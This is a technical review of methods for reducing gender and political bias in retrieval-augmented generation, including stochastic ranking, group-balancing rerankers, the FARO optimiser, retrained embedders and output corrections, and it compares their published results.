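Researchers were re-ordering search results for fairness before RAG became common. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, describe two early methods. FA*IR, an algorithm that Zehlike and colleagues published in 2017, guarantees a protected group a minimum presence near the top of a list. Fairness of exposure, which Singh and Joachims proposed in 2018, gives each item a share of the searcher's attention in proportion to its relevance. A fixed order can't do this for two equally relevant items, because one has to come first, so the method can vary the order between searches.

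Both methods were designed around how people read. Avula and colleagues note that a searcher's attention falls steadily down a ranked list. A language model instead receives the first k documents in full and nothing below them. If the model receives five documents, moving a biography from tenth place to sixth has no effect, while moving it from sixth to fifth lets it influence the answer. A received document's influence depends on the model's position weights, which don't always fall with rank. The user sees the answer and not the list, so a balanced list helps only if it leads to balanced answers.

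Re-ordering the retrieved documents can balance the answers in some tests. In the best results, the answers' bias score went from −0.8 to almost zero. But the loss of relevance and the reliability of the correction vary widely.

Reranking documents only for relevance doesn't also balance the context. Samuel and colleagues tested six relevance rerankers, including three that generate written reasoning before scoring a document, by re-ordering the top 500 articles for the TREC 2022 topics. Depending on the reranker and the starting list, relevance in the top ten ranged from poor to perfect (0.247 to 1.000), but the fairness score stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect. That score covers many combinations of characteristics, so it may not reveal changes in any one of them.

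Samuel and colleagues also publish scores for gender alone, multiplied by relevance. Dividing out the relevance gives about 0.98 for a starting list of mostly relevant articles, and between 0.90 and 0.98 after reranking. Some rerankers therefore seem to have made the gender balance slightly worse. No reranker can add a group that is missing from the candidate articles it receives.

### Randomising the order

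Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, applied fairness of exposure to RAG. Their concern was that an ordinary retriever returns the same five documents every time, so an equally useful sixth document never reaches the model. They replaced the fixed order with random draws in which better-scoring documents are more likely to come first:

chance that document d comes next = exp(s_d^α) / Σ exp(s_j^α)

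Here s is the retrieval score, rescaled to run from 1 to 2, and the sum covers the documents not yet drawn. A higher α makes the draw less random. If two documents have rescaled scores of 2 and 1.9, the higher-scoring one is only about 1.1 times as likely as the other to be drawn next at α = 1. At α = 4 it is about 19 times as likely, and at α = 8 it practically always comes first, as in an ordinary system.

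Kim and Diaz combined three retrievers with four language models and ran the 12 systems on seven personalisation tasks, in which the model uses items such as a person's earlier papers or news articles. For each question they sampled 100 rankings of five documents. They counted a document as useful if the model did better with that document alone than with none.

The detailed results include 24 comparisons with the fixed order, across one classification task and one writing task. With slight randomness, 20 of the 24 systems did at least as well as with the fixed order, but only three of the improvements were statistically significant. With almost complete randomness, all 24 did worse, by 0.03 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the best result the same model reached in any run. Between these extremes, quality usually changed little.

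Kim and Diaz suggest that randomness sometimes helps by removing distracting documents or letting in useful ones that the retriever had ranked too low. However, they grouped results by how evenly the draws had spread exposure and compared averages without pairing the questions, so some of the differences may reflect which questions fell into each group.

Choosing documents at random also did unusually little harm in these tasks. In the writing task, about 31% of the documents were useful, so a random draw of five would usually include at least one. A random draw from an encyclopedia with millions of articles would almost never include one. The language models were Flan models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may handle irrelevant documents differently.

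When the rankings spread exposure more evenly, the documents that supported the answers were generally more varied. But the answers drew on a smaller share of the retrieved documents, because more of those documents were of little use. When only a few were useful, the model relied on those few, so its use of sources could be less even than the ranking.

Giving equally useful documents the same exposure can still leave groups with unequal exposure. If 80 men's biographies and 20 women's are equally useful, women get 20% of the exposure. Tikoo tried this kind of random ranking on an evenly split collection of biographies. Women's exposure was 9.4%, compared with 12.5% under the standard ranking, a difference well within chance.

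### The same parameter with hospital records

*Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) used the parameter α to trade accuracy against group balance. For each of 4,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, BM25 found similar past patients, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the patient's main procedure from four options. The researchers repeated the random draw 100 times for each of 20 combinations of α and k, which came to 8.97 million prompts.

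The fairness score measures how far the groups' exposure is from their shares of the records, so a score of 0 is ideal and the target for women's exposure is 43%, not half. The table shows the results for gender. Accuracy was 0.80 without any retrieved patients.

| Retrieval | Accuracy, k = 5 | Gender imbalance, k = 5 | Accuracy, k = 100 | Gender imbalance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.92 | 0.324 | 0.90 | 0.221 |
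| α = 8 | 0.88 | 0.287 | 0.89 | 0.165 |
| α = 4 | 0.88 | 0.199 | 0.88 | 0.070 |
| α = 1 | 0.79 | 0.175 | 0.73 | 0.040 |

Lunardi and colleagues recommend α = 4 with more than five documents, and they describe the loss of accuracy from tuning α as negligible. The loss was about two percentage points with 100 documents and about four points with five documents. The four-point loss raises the error rate by half, from 8% to 12%, which may matter in a hospital.

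The scores at α = 1, the lowest in the table, look like those of a random draw. If the score is the distance between women's share of the retrieved patients and 43%, five patients picked at random would score about 0.18 on average, and 100 would score about 0.04. The measured scores were 0.175 and 0.040. Near-random retrieval would also explain why accuracy was slightly lower than without retrieval at k = 5, and much lower at k = 100.

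The study is also weak evidence about the fairness of answers. With the fixed order, accuracy for the two sides of each comparison (by gender, ethnicity, religion or insurance) already differed by no more than 0.01, so there was little to correct. The prompt listed only the procedures that similar patients had undergone, not whether those patients were men or women. The score also doesn't measure which group gained. Records may mostly retrieve patients of the same gender, in which case the fixed order would score badly without favouring men overall.

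### Enforcing a group mix

A reranker can also be designed to select a mix of groups directly. Tikoo compared the standard ranking with three alternatives, across 80 trials each. All four rankers picked five documents from 50 candidate biographies.

The forced-exposure ranker splits the candidates by gender and fills the list one place at a time. It normally picks the highest-scoring candidate left, but when the remaining places are needed to reach roughly half men and half women, it picks from the underrepresented gender. The representative stochastic ranker draws documents at random, as Kim and Diaz did, but tracks women's rank-weighted exposure as the list grows. It raises the chance of drawing a woman when that exposure is below half and lowers the chance when it is above half. When too few places remain to reach the target, it draws only women.

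| Ranker | Women's exposure | Average distance from 50% | Women among cited sources | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 41.9 points | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 40.8 points | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 25.2 points | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.3% | 4.3 points | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Forced exposure almost tripled women's share of the cited sources without reducing the share of correct citations. Women were still well short of half, probably because the method placed them low in the ranking. If two women fill the last two of five places, they get about 28% of the rank-weighted exposure, which is very close to the measured average. A rule that applies only when few places are left tends to produce that order.

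The representative stochastic ranker gave women and men almost equal exposure, but women made up 63% of the sources cited in the answers. Only 61% of the people named had a correct citation from the context, a drop Tikoo attributes to less relevant documents. A model asked to name leaders in a field may skip a biography from another field, or name someone who isn't in the context.

The two rankers may not have been tested under the same conditions. Forced exposure produced at least one list with no women, which should happen only if there were none among the candidates. The representative stochastic ranker never gave women less than 21.4% of the exposure. Either the trials covered different fields or the rankers were given different candidates, and in both cases part of the gap between their results could be due to that difference rather than the ranking rule.

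Haque and colleagues propose a reranker that avoids leaving one group until the end. It adds documents one at a time and keeps every prefix of the list (the top one, the top two and so on) as close as possible to a target mix. With a target of half, the result roughly alternates between men and women. In an alternating list of five, women get about 36% of the exposure if a man comes first and about 64% if a woman does, so the system would need to vary who comes first to balance exposure across many questions.

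Haque and colleagues tested this reranker on a task in which a model classifies people's occupations. Of all the methods they compared, it produced the lowest NDKL, which measures distance from a target mix, with both a word-matching retriever and an embedder. The full system also had the smallest gap between groups in the model's decisions and kept most of its accuracy. But it adjusts the model's outputs as well as the list, so this result doesn't show that reranking alone narrows the gap.

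Park and colleagues tested a reranker that evens out the numbers of documents associated with men and women in the top five. It narrowed the gender gap in the answers on one dataset but widened it on the other. On the TREC questions, the average size of the gap across nine topics fell from 0.0156 to 0.0112, and accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.1%. On RoMQA, the gap rose from 0.0169 to 0.0193.

They suggest that on RoMQA the reranker mostly swapped documents about people who weren't candidates in the question. Adding a biography of a woman who isn't a candidate makes the count more even but gives the model no evidence for choosing the woman who is. The improvement on TREC may have been partly accidental, because almost a third of the documents in the original lists weren't about a person, and the reranker could replace them with biographies.

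### Choosing documents by their predicted effect

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, FARO, limits bias in the answers rather than in the list of retrieved documents. It searches for the most relevant documents that keep the answers' predicted bias score between −0.1 and 0.1. The prediction comes from the researchers' fitted equation with position weights.

The limit applies to the average over all questions, so whether a woman's biography is a good choice for one question depends on what the system retrieves for the others. With 220 questions, 20 candidates each and several positions, checking every combination is impossible. FARO makes the problem manageable in four steps.

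It first replaces the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the square of the predicted bias R:

total relevance − λR²

The number λ sets how much balance matters compared with relevance. The questions can't yet be treated separately, because the effect of one choice on R² depends on how large R already is.

The next step uses the fact that a parabola lies on or above all of its tangent lines. For any number θ,

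R² ≥ 2θR − θ²

and the two sides are equal when θ = R. FARO picks a value of θ and uses the straight line in place of the square. R is an average over the questions plus a constant, so a penalty proportional to R splits into a separate amount for each question. Writing μ for 2λθ and |Q| for the number of questions, each document gets an adjusted score at each position:

adjusted score = relevance − (μ/|Q|) × position weight × a

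Here a is +1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man, so a negative μ raises the scores of documents about women and lowers the scores of those about men.

Suppose that a man's document has a relevance of 0.80 and a woman's has 0.78, the position weight is 0.5, and μ/|Q| is −0.05:

man: 0.80 − (−0.05) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.775

woman: 0.78 − (−0.05) × 0.5 × (+1) = 0.805

FARO chooses the woman's document. With these settings, it would do so whenever her document trailed the man's by less than 0.05 in relevance. At a position with a weight of 0.1, that margin would shrink to 0.01 and the man's document would stay. The method gives up relevance mainly where changing the document has a large effect on the answer.

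The third step fills all k positions for each question. This is an assignment problem, like giving workers different jobs to maximise their total output. The standard Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.

FARO then repeats the process for 81 values of μ between −20 and 20. It discards every solution whose predicted bias is outside the limit and keeps the most relevant of the rest. Because it tries only these values and replaces the squared term with straight lines, it may miss a slightly better combination.

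FARO can make some of the correction without reducing relevance, by moving a woman's document to a more influential position. It adds up relevance without regard to order, so the total falls only when it replaces a document. If two positions have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, a woman's document and a man's together contribute 0.3 to a question's predicted score when the woman's comes first and −0.3 when the man's does.

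### Results and failures

The table shows the gender results for two and five documents. Relevance is 1 if the system used the k most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 if it used the k least relevant.

| Model | Documents | Ordinary ranking | FARO | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.885 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.988 |
| Gemma | 2 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.836 |
| Gemma | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.972 |
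| Mistral | 2 | −0.76 | 0.08 | 0.834 |
| Mistral | 5 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.912 |
| Qwen | 2 | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.830 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.953 |

With two or three documents, every model's score was within the limit, but with five, only Qwen's was. With two documents, Llama went from naming a man nine times out of ten to an almost even split. On politics, FARO met the limit in eight of 12 settings, bringing the total to 17 of 24, although the *predicted* score was within the limit in all 24.

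FARO can fail to balance the answers when its prediction is poor, as Gemma's results show. With five gender documents, where the equation fitted Gemma's answers badly, the measured score was −0.25. On politics, FARO kept the most relevant documents for Gemma at every context size because it predicted that the answers would be balanced enough. The measured scores were between −0.13 and −0.155, hardly different from those under ordinary ranking.

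Gemma's improvement on gender is also hard to interpret. The model already refused often under ordinary ranking, and Zhao and colleagues do not report refusal rates for FARO, so some of its move towards zero could have come from refusing more often.

Prediction errors matter more because FARO searches for the most relevant solution. If relevance falls as the answers become more balanced, that solution will usually be close to the limit, and a small error can put the measured score outside it. All three misses on gender were towards men, which is consistent with this explanation. To keep the answers within 0.1, a builder could aim for a predicted score within 0.05, though this would reduce relevance somewhat further.

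Zhao and colleagues compared FARO with linear programming, a standard optimisation method that can assign fractions of documents to positions and then round them. The two had similar relevance scores. Linear programming found no solution for Qwen on politics with three or five documents, and its measured gender scores were outside the limit in six of 12 settings, compared with three for FARO. Linear programming was faster with few candidates, but FARO was faster with more than about 40 per question. In the main tests, both took less than half a second for the whole set of questions, so computing time matters little compared with the work of fitting the position weights.

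### Why balance costs more when one group is rare

Zhao and colleagues found a sharper trade-off for gender than for politics, the topic on which their collection was balanced. For Llama with two documents, relevance fell to 0.984 on politics and 0.885 on gender.

A larger group is likely to have better top matches. The occupation collection has 1,143 male philosophers and 89 female ones. Even if both groups' relevance scores followed the same bell curve, the best of the 1,143 would on average score about 0.8 standard deviations above the best of the 89. The retriever would also run out of close matches among the women sooner, so each extra woman's biography would lower the relevance of the results by more than the one before.

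The candidate list makes this worse, because FARO considered only the 20 most relevant documents for each question. If each had a one in ten chance of being about a woman, about 12% of the questions would have no candidate about a woman, and re-ordering could not add one. A longer list would help, but the added documents would be less relevant.

Re-ordering lowers relevance more when the documents have to move the answers further, as well as when suitable documents are rare. Qwen leans strongly liberal, so balancing its political answers required many more conservative documents than an even mix. Its relevance with five documents fell to 0.877 on politics, compared with 0.953 on gender, even though the political collection was balanced.

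The relevance scale makes it hard to judge how much a user would notice the loss of relevance. A score of 0.885 means the system lost 11.5% of the distance between the best and worst pairs of candidates. If the best pair averaged a cosine similarity of 0.90 and the worst 0.80, the loss would be only about 0.01 per document. The 20 candidates may be almost equally suitable for a broad question but differ more for a narrow one. These tests also can't show whether lower relevance led to worse answers, because both options were acceptable for every question.

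### Correcting each topic separately

FARO balances the average over all questions, and it changes documents for the questions where this loses the least relevance. For an occupation such as singer, where women's biographies are plentiful, the best woman's biography may be almost as relevant as the best man's. For philosopher, it may be much less relevant. FARO could therefore reach an overall score of zero with the least loss of relevance by favouring women among singers and leaving the philosophers mostly male. Zhao and colleagues don't report scores by occupation, so it is unclear how much this happened.

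Park and colleagues try to avoid the problem by training a separate version of the reranker for each topic. They first measure which gender the system favours on that topic. They then give the language model each retrieved document on its own and generate five replies to the question each time. For a topic on which the system favours men, a document that leads to the woman's name in four of the five replies ranks above one that always leads to the man's.

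Training pushes the reranker to score the preferred document higher. It maximises the following probability, in which the difference is the preferred document's score minus the other's:

1 / (1 + exp(−difference))

A second term penalises the reranker for moving far from its original scores, which limits the loss of accuracy. The method doesn't need gender labels for the documents, because the model's replies show which candidate each document supports.

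| Test | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoMQA | 0.0169 | 0.0083 | 55.1% | 55.2% |
| TREC | 0.0156 | 0.0094 | 89.9% | 90.2% |

The gap fell by 51% on RoMQA and 40% on TREC, with no drop in accuracy. The training documents came only from RoMQA, so the TREC result is stronger evidence than it may appear. In each dataset, eight of the nine topics moved in the intended direction. On RoMQA the exception was medicine. Its questions often asked about details that biographies rarely mention, such as a cause of death, so few documents led the model to name either candidate.

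When Park and colleagues trained a single reranker for all nine topics, the RoMQA gap rose slightly, to 0.0175. The shared reranker shifted answers in the direction most topics needed, which moved the other topics further from balance. The same could happen with any correction that treats every question alike.

The absolute gains are small, since the original gap was under two percentage points. FARO started from much larger skews, so the two methods' percentage reductions aren't comparable. The reduction was smaller, at about a third, when Park and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reranker. All nine topics had a stable tilt, and without one there is no reliable direction in which to train the reranker.

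## Can changing the collection, the retriever or the model balance the answers?

A reranker can choose only from the documents that the retriever gives it, so it can't help when almost none of them are about one of the groups. Builders can also change the collection, retrain the retriever, or change the model or its output. Each approach has made answers more balanced in some tests. Retraining the retriever has the best evidence for changing who gets named, but the correction has to match the model and the type of question.

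### Adding and removing documents

The occupation collection holds 55,043 men's biographies and 18,774 women's. Balancing the totals by removal would mean deleting 36,269 men's biographies, almost half the collection. Balancing the philosophers would leave only 89 of the 1,143 men. Kim and colleagues object that filtering out documents can lose knowledge. The loss would also affect questions unrelated to group balance. If a user asked what a philosopher whose biography had been deleted had written, the model would have to answer from memory or decline.

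Adding documents avoids this loss, but someone has to find or write them. Duplicating existing documents is no substitute. An exact copy of a woman's biography gets the same similarity score as the original, so a man's biography that outranks the original also outranks the copy.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of a collection's balance by building small collections from documents that their original embedder had ranked highly. The gender collection had 176 documents about men and 176 about women, and the political one had 1,282 from each side. They varied the mix and measured bias in the largest Llama model's answers. With the original embedder, the answers' bias score rose linearly with the collection's, so rebalancing the collection does affect answers.

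However, an even collection did not produce even answers. Kim and colleagues had to use a retrained embedder to bring the score to about zero. Similarly, women received only an eighth of the exposure in Tikoo's evenly split collection. A builder who changes only the collection may need to skew it towards the scarce group, which requires more additions or deletions than balancing it.

### A small counter-stereotypical set

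Instead of changing the main collection, a builder can add a few passages that counter stereotypes. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *CatRAG*, built a small set of factual statements, for example that a substantial fraction of nurses are men. They balanced the set by group and topic, removed near-duplicates and screened it for toxic text. A word-matching retriever added three passages to each question. The researchers instructed the model to use these passages and to answer "Not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient.

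CatRAG combines this retrieval with a change to the model's internal word vectors. Ranjan and colleagues also tested each part separately on 1,000 gender questions from BBQ, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Their bias score is the share of answers that fit a stereotype minus the share that go against it.

| Version | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9% | 0.63 |
| Retrieval only | 65.3% | 0.24 |
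| Changed word vectors only | 70.5% | 0.15 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.01 |

Retrieval alone removed over half of the measured bias, although the first row seems to be the wrong baseline because its figures match the original model's average over four categories of question. Elsewhere in the paper, Ranjan and colleagues report 52.3% accuracy and a bias score of 0.59 for gender questions alone. Against that baseline, retrieval raised accuracy by 13 points, not 16, which is still far more than the margin of error.

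The passages may not have caused the whole improvement, because the instruction to answer "Not enough information" could help even if the passages were useless. Ranjan and colleagues say that every method used the same prompts, but the published prompt refers to evidence that the original model did not receive. Running the same prompt with unrelated passages would show how much the passages' content matters.

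The original model's score is also surprisingly high. Hu and colleagues measured only 2.2 on a scale of 100, equivalent to 0.022 here, for the 3-billion-parameter version of the same Llama. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and with such a large gap, it is risky to expect the same improvement in another system.

The wording of the added passages matters too. When Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala reversed stereotypes, unsupported claims about both groups often became more common. Ranjan and colleagues instead wrote examples stating that men and women do the same jobs, which gives the model no reason to pick either person. But they wrote these examples with BBQ's scenes in mind, whereas someone building an ordinary system would have to predict which stereotypes users' questions might raise.

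### Training an embedder to lean the other way

Kim and colleagues focused on the embedder because it is much smaller than the language model. They also wanted to avoid retraining the language model, which can make it lose other skills and write worse.

Their training used 172 questions about public figures and 600 political questions. They searched several collections three times for each question, once with the original wording and twice with added requests. The added requests were for a woman's name and a man's name, or, for political questions, a liberal and a conservative perspective. GPT-4o mini then labelled the results. Training moved each question's vector closer to documents about women or, for political questions, documents with conservative views, and further from the others.

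Retraining every part of an embedder can damage its general ability to find relevant text, so Kim and colleagues tried two lighter methods. One changed only the last one to four layers. The other retrained the whole embedder and then averaged its old and new weights:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × original weight + λ × retrained weight

The merged embedder stays close to the original at λ = 0.1 and is nearly the same as the retrained one at λ = 0.9. Varying the method, the learning rate and the length of training produced 60 embedders for each task. Each took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor.

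On the validation collection, the gender score of the retrieved documents rose from −0.52 to as high as 1.00, which means every document was about a woman. Light training reversed the lean with little loss of accuracy on a small set of Wikipedia questions, but heavier training reduced accuracy. The effect also carried over to subjects absent from training, such as astronomy and architecture.

The next table shows the document score at which each model's answers balanced. It also gives the matching embedder's score on seven general search tests, from 0 to 1, based on the relevance of its first result. The original embedder scored 0.526.

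| Model | Gender: document score | Gender: search quality | Politics: document score | Politics: search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.519 | 0.40 | 0.481 |
| Llama 70B | 0.34 | 0.528 | 0.11 | 0.503 |
| Llama 405B | 0.32 | 0.528 | 0.04 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.35 | 0.526 | 0.43 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.38 | 0.526 | −0.22 | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.519 | 0.53 | 0.486 |

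Balancing gender barely lowered scores on these search tests. Balancing politics lowered them by up to 9%, with the largest losses in the three models that needed the strongest conservative lean. The tests cover subjects such as finance and Covid-19, so they show that the embedders still worked on other subjects, but not whether the documents about women were as relevant to the gender questions as the documents they replaced.

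Kim and colleagues also tried two methods that required no training. The first strengthened the part of each question's vector that pointed in the same direction as the word "female" or "republican". It could balance the answers, but search quality fell to 0.419 or lower on gender. The second picked randomly from the top three or eight results. It had no noticeable effect, because most of those results leaned the same way.

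### Why a neutral retriever is usually not enough

The linear model from the sensitivity experiments explains why the balancing embedders lean towards women. With s as the sensitivity, E as the documents' bias score and c as the answers' score when E is zero, it reads:

answer bias = s × E + c

Setting the answer bias to zero gives the score the documents need:

E = −c / s

With a neutral retriever (E = 0), the bias in the answers equals c, so the answers are balanced only if the model itself is unbiased. All six models still favoured men when the documents were balanced, so c was negative and E had to be positive to balance the answers.

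Using the model's score without retrieval for c gives the wrong target. Llama 8B scored −0.52 without documents, and its sensitivity was about 0.98, estimated from the original embedder's result and the balancing point. With those figures, the target would be an E of 0.53, but the answers balanced at 0.38. At 0.53, they would have favoured women by about 0.15.

When a model has low sensitivity, the documents need a large lean to balance its answers, even if the model is almost neutral. Gemma 27B's political answers scored only about 0.02 with balanced documents, but because its sensitivity was about 0.1, the documents had to lean liberal by 0.22 to remove that skew. A builder might reasonably leave such a small skew alone.

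No retriever can balance the answers if c is larger than s in absolute value. Kim and colleagues tested ten models and report this problem only for Qwen 2 7B on politics. They suggest that rewording the prompt could make such a model rely more on the documents. That might make balance possible, but it would also make the model more responsive to any other skew in the documents.

### When the model, the collection or the topic changes

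An embedder that balances one model's answers can badly skew another's. Mistral's political answers balanced when the documents scored 0.53, while Llama 405B's balanced at 0.04, with a sensitivity of about 1. If a builder replaced Mistral with Llama 405B and kept the embedder that balanced Mistral, the answers would score about 0.49 towards conservative views. With the original embedder, they had scored −0.47, so a liberal skew would become a conservative one of about the same size. The risk was much smaller for gender, where all six models balanced at similar document scores.

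Small changes to the collection did less harm. In the test with changed collections, the embedder that balanced the answers on an even mix also kept them near balance when the mix shifted slightly. With an embedder that had a much stronger lean, the answers were less predictable and no longer changed linearly with the mix. That embedder probably kept retrieving documents about women until few suitable ones remained.

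Differences between topics were a bigger problem when Park and colleagues tested the method on their own data. Most topics in RoMQA favoured women, so they retrained another small embedder to favour men. The average size of the gender gap across nine topics barely changed, from 0.0169 to 0.0162, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. On questions about actors and filmmakers, which already favoured men, the gap grew from 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

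When Park and colleagues trained a separate embedder for each topic, the average gap fell by 30%, to 0.0118. Their separately trained rerankers reduced it by 51%. They attribute the difference to the training signal, since the embedders learned from the gender of each document's subject and not from the model's replies.

The simplest way to change the retriever is to choose a different ready-made embedder. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) recommends this for searching police records, arguing that organisations can reduce bias at low cost by comparing embedders first. This suits a search tool whose users read the documents themselves. In a RAG system, though, answers may still be skewed even with the least biased embedder, because the language model adds its own bias.

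### Letting the model judge the documents

Zhang and colleagues proposed two corrections that use the language model's own judgement without changing its weights. They tested both on the 1,000 stereotyped sentences described earlier.

The first method, FairFT, retrains the retriever. For each training sentence, it fetches 20 documents and measures how likely the model is to give the fair answer with each one as context. Training then moves the retriever's document scores closer to those probabilities. The second method, FairFilter, needs no training. It prompts the model to flag retrieved documents that could introduce bias, and removes them. It then prompts the model to identify any removed documents that are critical to answering the question, and restores those.

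The table shows the share of stereotypes each model agreed with when the documents came from Wikipedia. FairFT can't be used with BM25, which has no weights to train.

| Model | Retriever | No correction | FairFT | FairFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Contriever | 0.431 | 0.399 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BM25 | 0.167 | — | 0.226 |
| Mistral 7B | Contriever | 0.356 | 0.346 | 0.367 |
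| Mistral 7B | BM25 | 0.320 | — | 0.308 |
| Llama 3 8B | Contriever | 0.163 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3 8B | BM25 | 0.154 | — | 0.036 |

FairFilter greatly reduced agreement for the 8B Llama with both retrievers and for the 1B Llama with Contriever. But it made the 1B Llama worse with BM25, from 0.167 to 0.226. That increase is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the documents came from web pages, however, the same model and retriever improved from 0.407 to 0.056. Mistral hardly changed with Wikipedia and got slightly worse with web pages.

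Results on a separate set of factual questions suggest why the models differ. The 1B Llama answered 11.2% correctly without documents, 12.1% with Contriever's documents, and 10.2% after filtering them. It may have discarded so many that it was answering almost without documents. That would also explain its low agreement with stereotypes, since it agreed with only 2.3% of them when it had no documents. Mistral's accuracy didn't change, so it may have kept nearly all the documents.

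The 8B Llama seems to have filtered more selectively. Its accuracy with Contriever rose slightly, from 17.9% to 18.5%, and stayed above its 16.1% without documents. So FairFilter depends on a model that can tell harmful documents from useful ones. It also adds one model call for each document, or two if the first check removes the document.

FairFT worked best for the 1B Llama with web pages, where it cut agreement from 0.571 to 0.242. Most of its other effects were small. With web pages, neither FairFT nor FairFilter made much difference for larger models, and FairFilter raised GPT-4o mini's agreement from 0.226 to 0.256.

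Neither method directly addresses who gets named. A male novelist's biography may contain nothing that a filter should remove, even if every other retrieved biography is about a man. Park and colleagues point out a similar limit in FairFT. In their test the fair answer is "Both", so knowing which documents lead to that answer doesn't show which gender the system favours when it names only one person.

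### Changing the model or its output

CatRAG's other component changes the model more directly. It compares the vectors of demographic words, such as "man" and "woman", with those of occupations, and keeps the directions in which occupations differ a lot and demographic words differ little. The rest of the model stays the same. This was the stronger component in the separate tests, but it requires access to the model's weights and well-chosen words for the comparison. It could also make the model worse at following a scene in which two people differ only in gender, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether this happened.

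Haque and colleagues adjust the model's output after their reranker has balanced the list as far as it can. The model scores each possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities. Their system measures which way the final list still leans and corrects the scores slightly in response, aiming mainly at close decisions.

In an invented example, a model reads about a woman and gives "nurse" a score of 1.2 and "surgeon" a score of 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 55% and 45%. Adding 0.3 to the score for "surgeon" raises its probability to 52% and changes the answer, even if the retrieved list still leans towards female nurses. If the scores had been 4.0 and 1.0, the same correction would have lowered the probability of "nurse" only from 95% to 94%.

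The method doesn't retrain the model, and builders can tune it to different standards of fairness. One is equal opportunity, under which the model correctly identifies surgeons equally often in each group. The method suits tasks with a fixed set of answers. When a model writes freely, a correction to the score of its next word has no simple relationship to how many women the finished answer names.

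Park and colleagues tested a more general correction, but it failed. It compared the model's word probabilities with those produced by a prompt describing gender discrimination, and used the comparison to discourage biased wording. On RoMQA the average gap rose slightly, from 0.0169 to 0.0174. The method had no information about which gender each topic favoured, so it could not determine which direction to correct in.

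### Comparing the corrections

| Change | Main cost | Needed in advance | If the model or collection changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing documents | Finding documents or losing knowledge | Group labels and a target mix | New documents can undo it, and a new model may need a different mix |
| Counter-stereotypical passages | Writing them and processing longer prompts | The stereotypes that questions may raise | New subjects need new passages |
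| Retrained embedder | Under two processor-hours per version, plus testing | Labelled training documents and the model's response to them | A new model can reverse the skew, but small collection changes matter less |
| FairFilter | One or two model calls per document | Whether the model judges documents well | A new model may remove too much or too little |
| Output correction | Access to the model's answer scores | Group labels and a fairness standard | A new model probably needs new settings |

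Retraining an embedder takes more work than the training time suggests. Zhao and colleagues object that builders also have to create training data and repeat the experiments that relate document bias to answer bias, and that a retrained embedder still gives only imprecise control. If retraining changes the document vectors, builders must also recompute them for the whole collection. CatRAG adds time to every question. The full system took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long to answer as the original model, mainly because the prompts were longer.

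Another reason Park and colleagues prefer changing the reranker is that theirs processes the question and document together, so it can identify which candidate the document supports for that question. An embedder computes each document's vector before it receives a question. Changing the reranker also leaves the list of retrieved documents intact, while a retrained embedder can drop useful documents that no later step can recover.

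That argument is convincing when the candidate list contains suitable documents about both groups. If it doesn't, the builder needs to change the retriever, and if the collection lacks such documents too, someone has to add them. Output corrections make most sense as a final adjustment, because they can change the model's choice but can't give it information about people missing from the context.

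### Does a tilted retriever mislead people who read the sources?

In Kim and colleagues' gender test, about two-thirds of the documents had to be about women to balance the answers. In the political test, about 77% had to be conservative to balance Mistral's answers. Many RAG systems show users the documents behind an answer, so someone who opened them to find out what people had written on the subject could get the wrong impression, even if every document was accurate.

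The original retriever is skewed too. The political documents it returned scored −0.43, which means about 72% were liberal if every document took a side. But that lean was an unplanned result of the collection and the embedder. A builder who adds a tilt deliberately shows readers a skewed selection to cancel a bias that exists only in the language model. If the builder later changes the model, the tilt may no longer help.

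How much this matters depends on what people use the sources for. If a user wants the name of a good novelist, a list with more women than men does little harm, because the extra women are also good answers. But a list tilted to suit Mistral could mislead a user who wants to know what most of the evidence on the minimum wage shows. A tilted embedder could also affect answers to unrelated questions, because its training carries over to new subjects.

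If a system gave the model the tilted list of documents but showed users an ordinary one, users could not check the answer against the text that produced it. Showing both lists, with a clear explanation, would be more honest but would take readers more effort. Correcting the output leaves the sources unchanged, but the answer may then favour a choice that those sources support less strongly. When people rely on the sources as evidence, a builder should avoid a deliberate tilt and accept some remaining skew in the answers.
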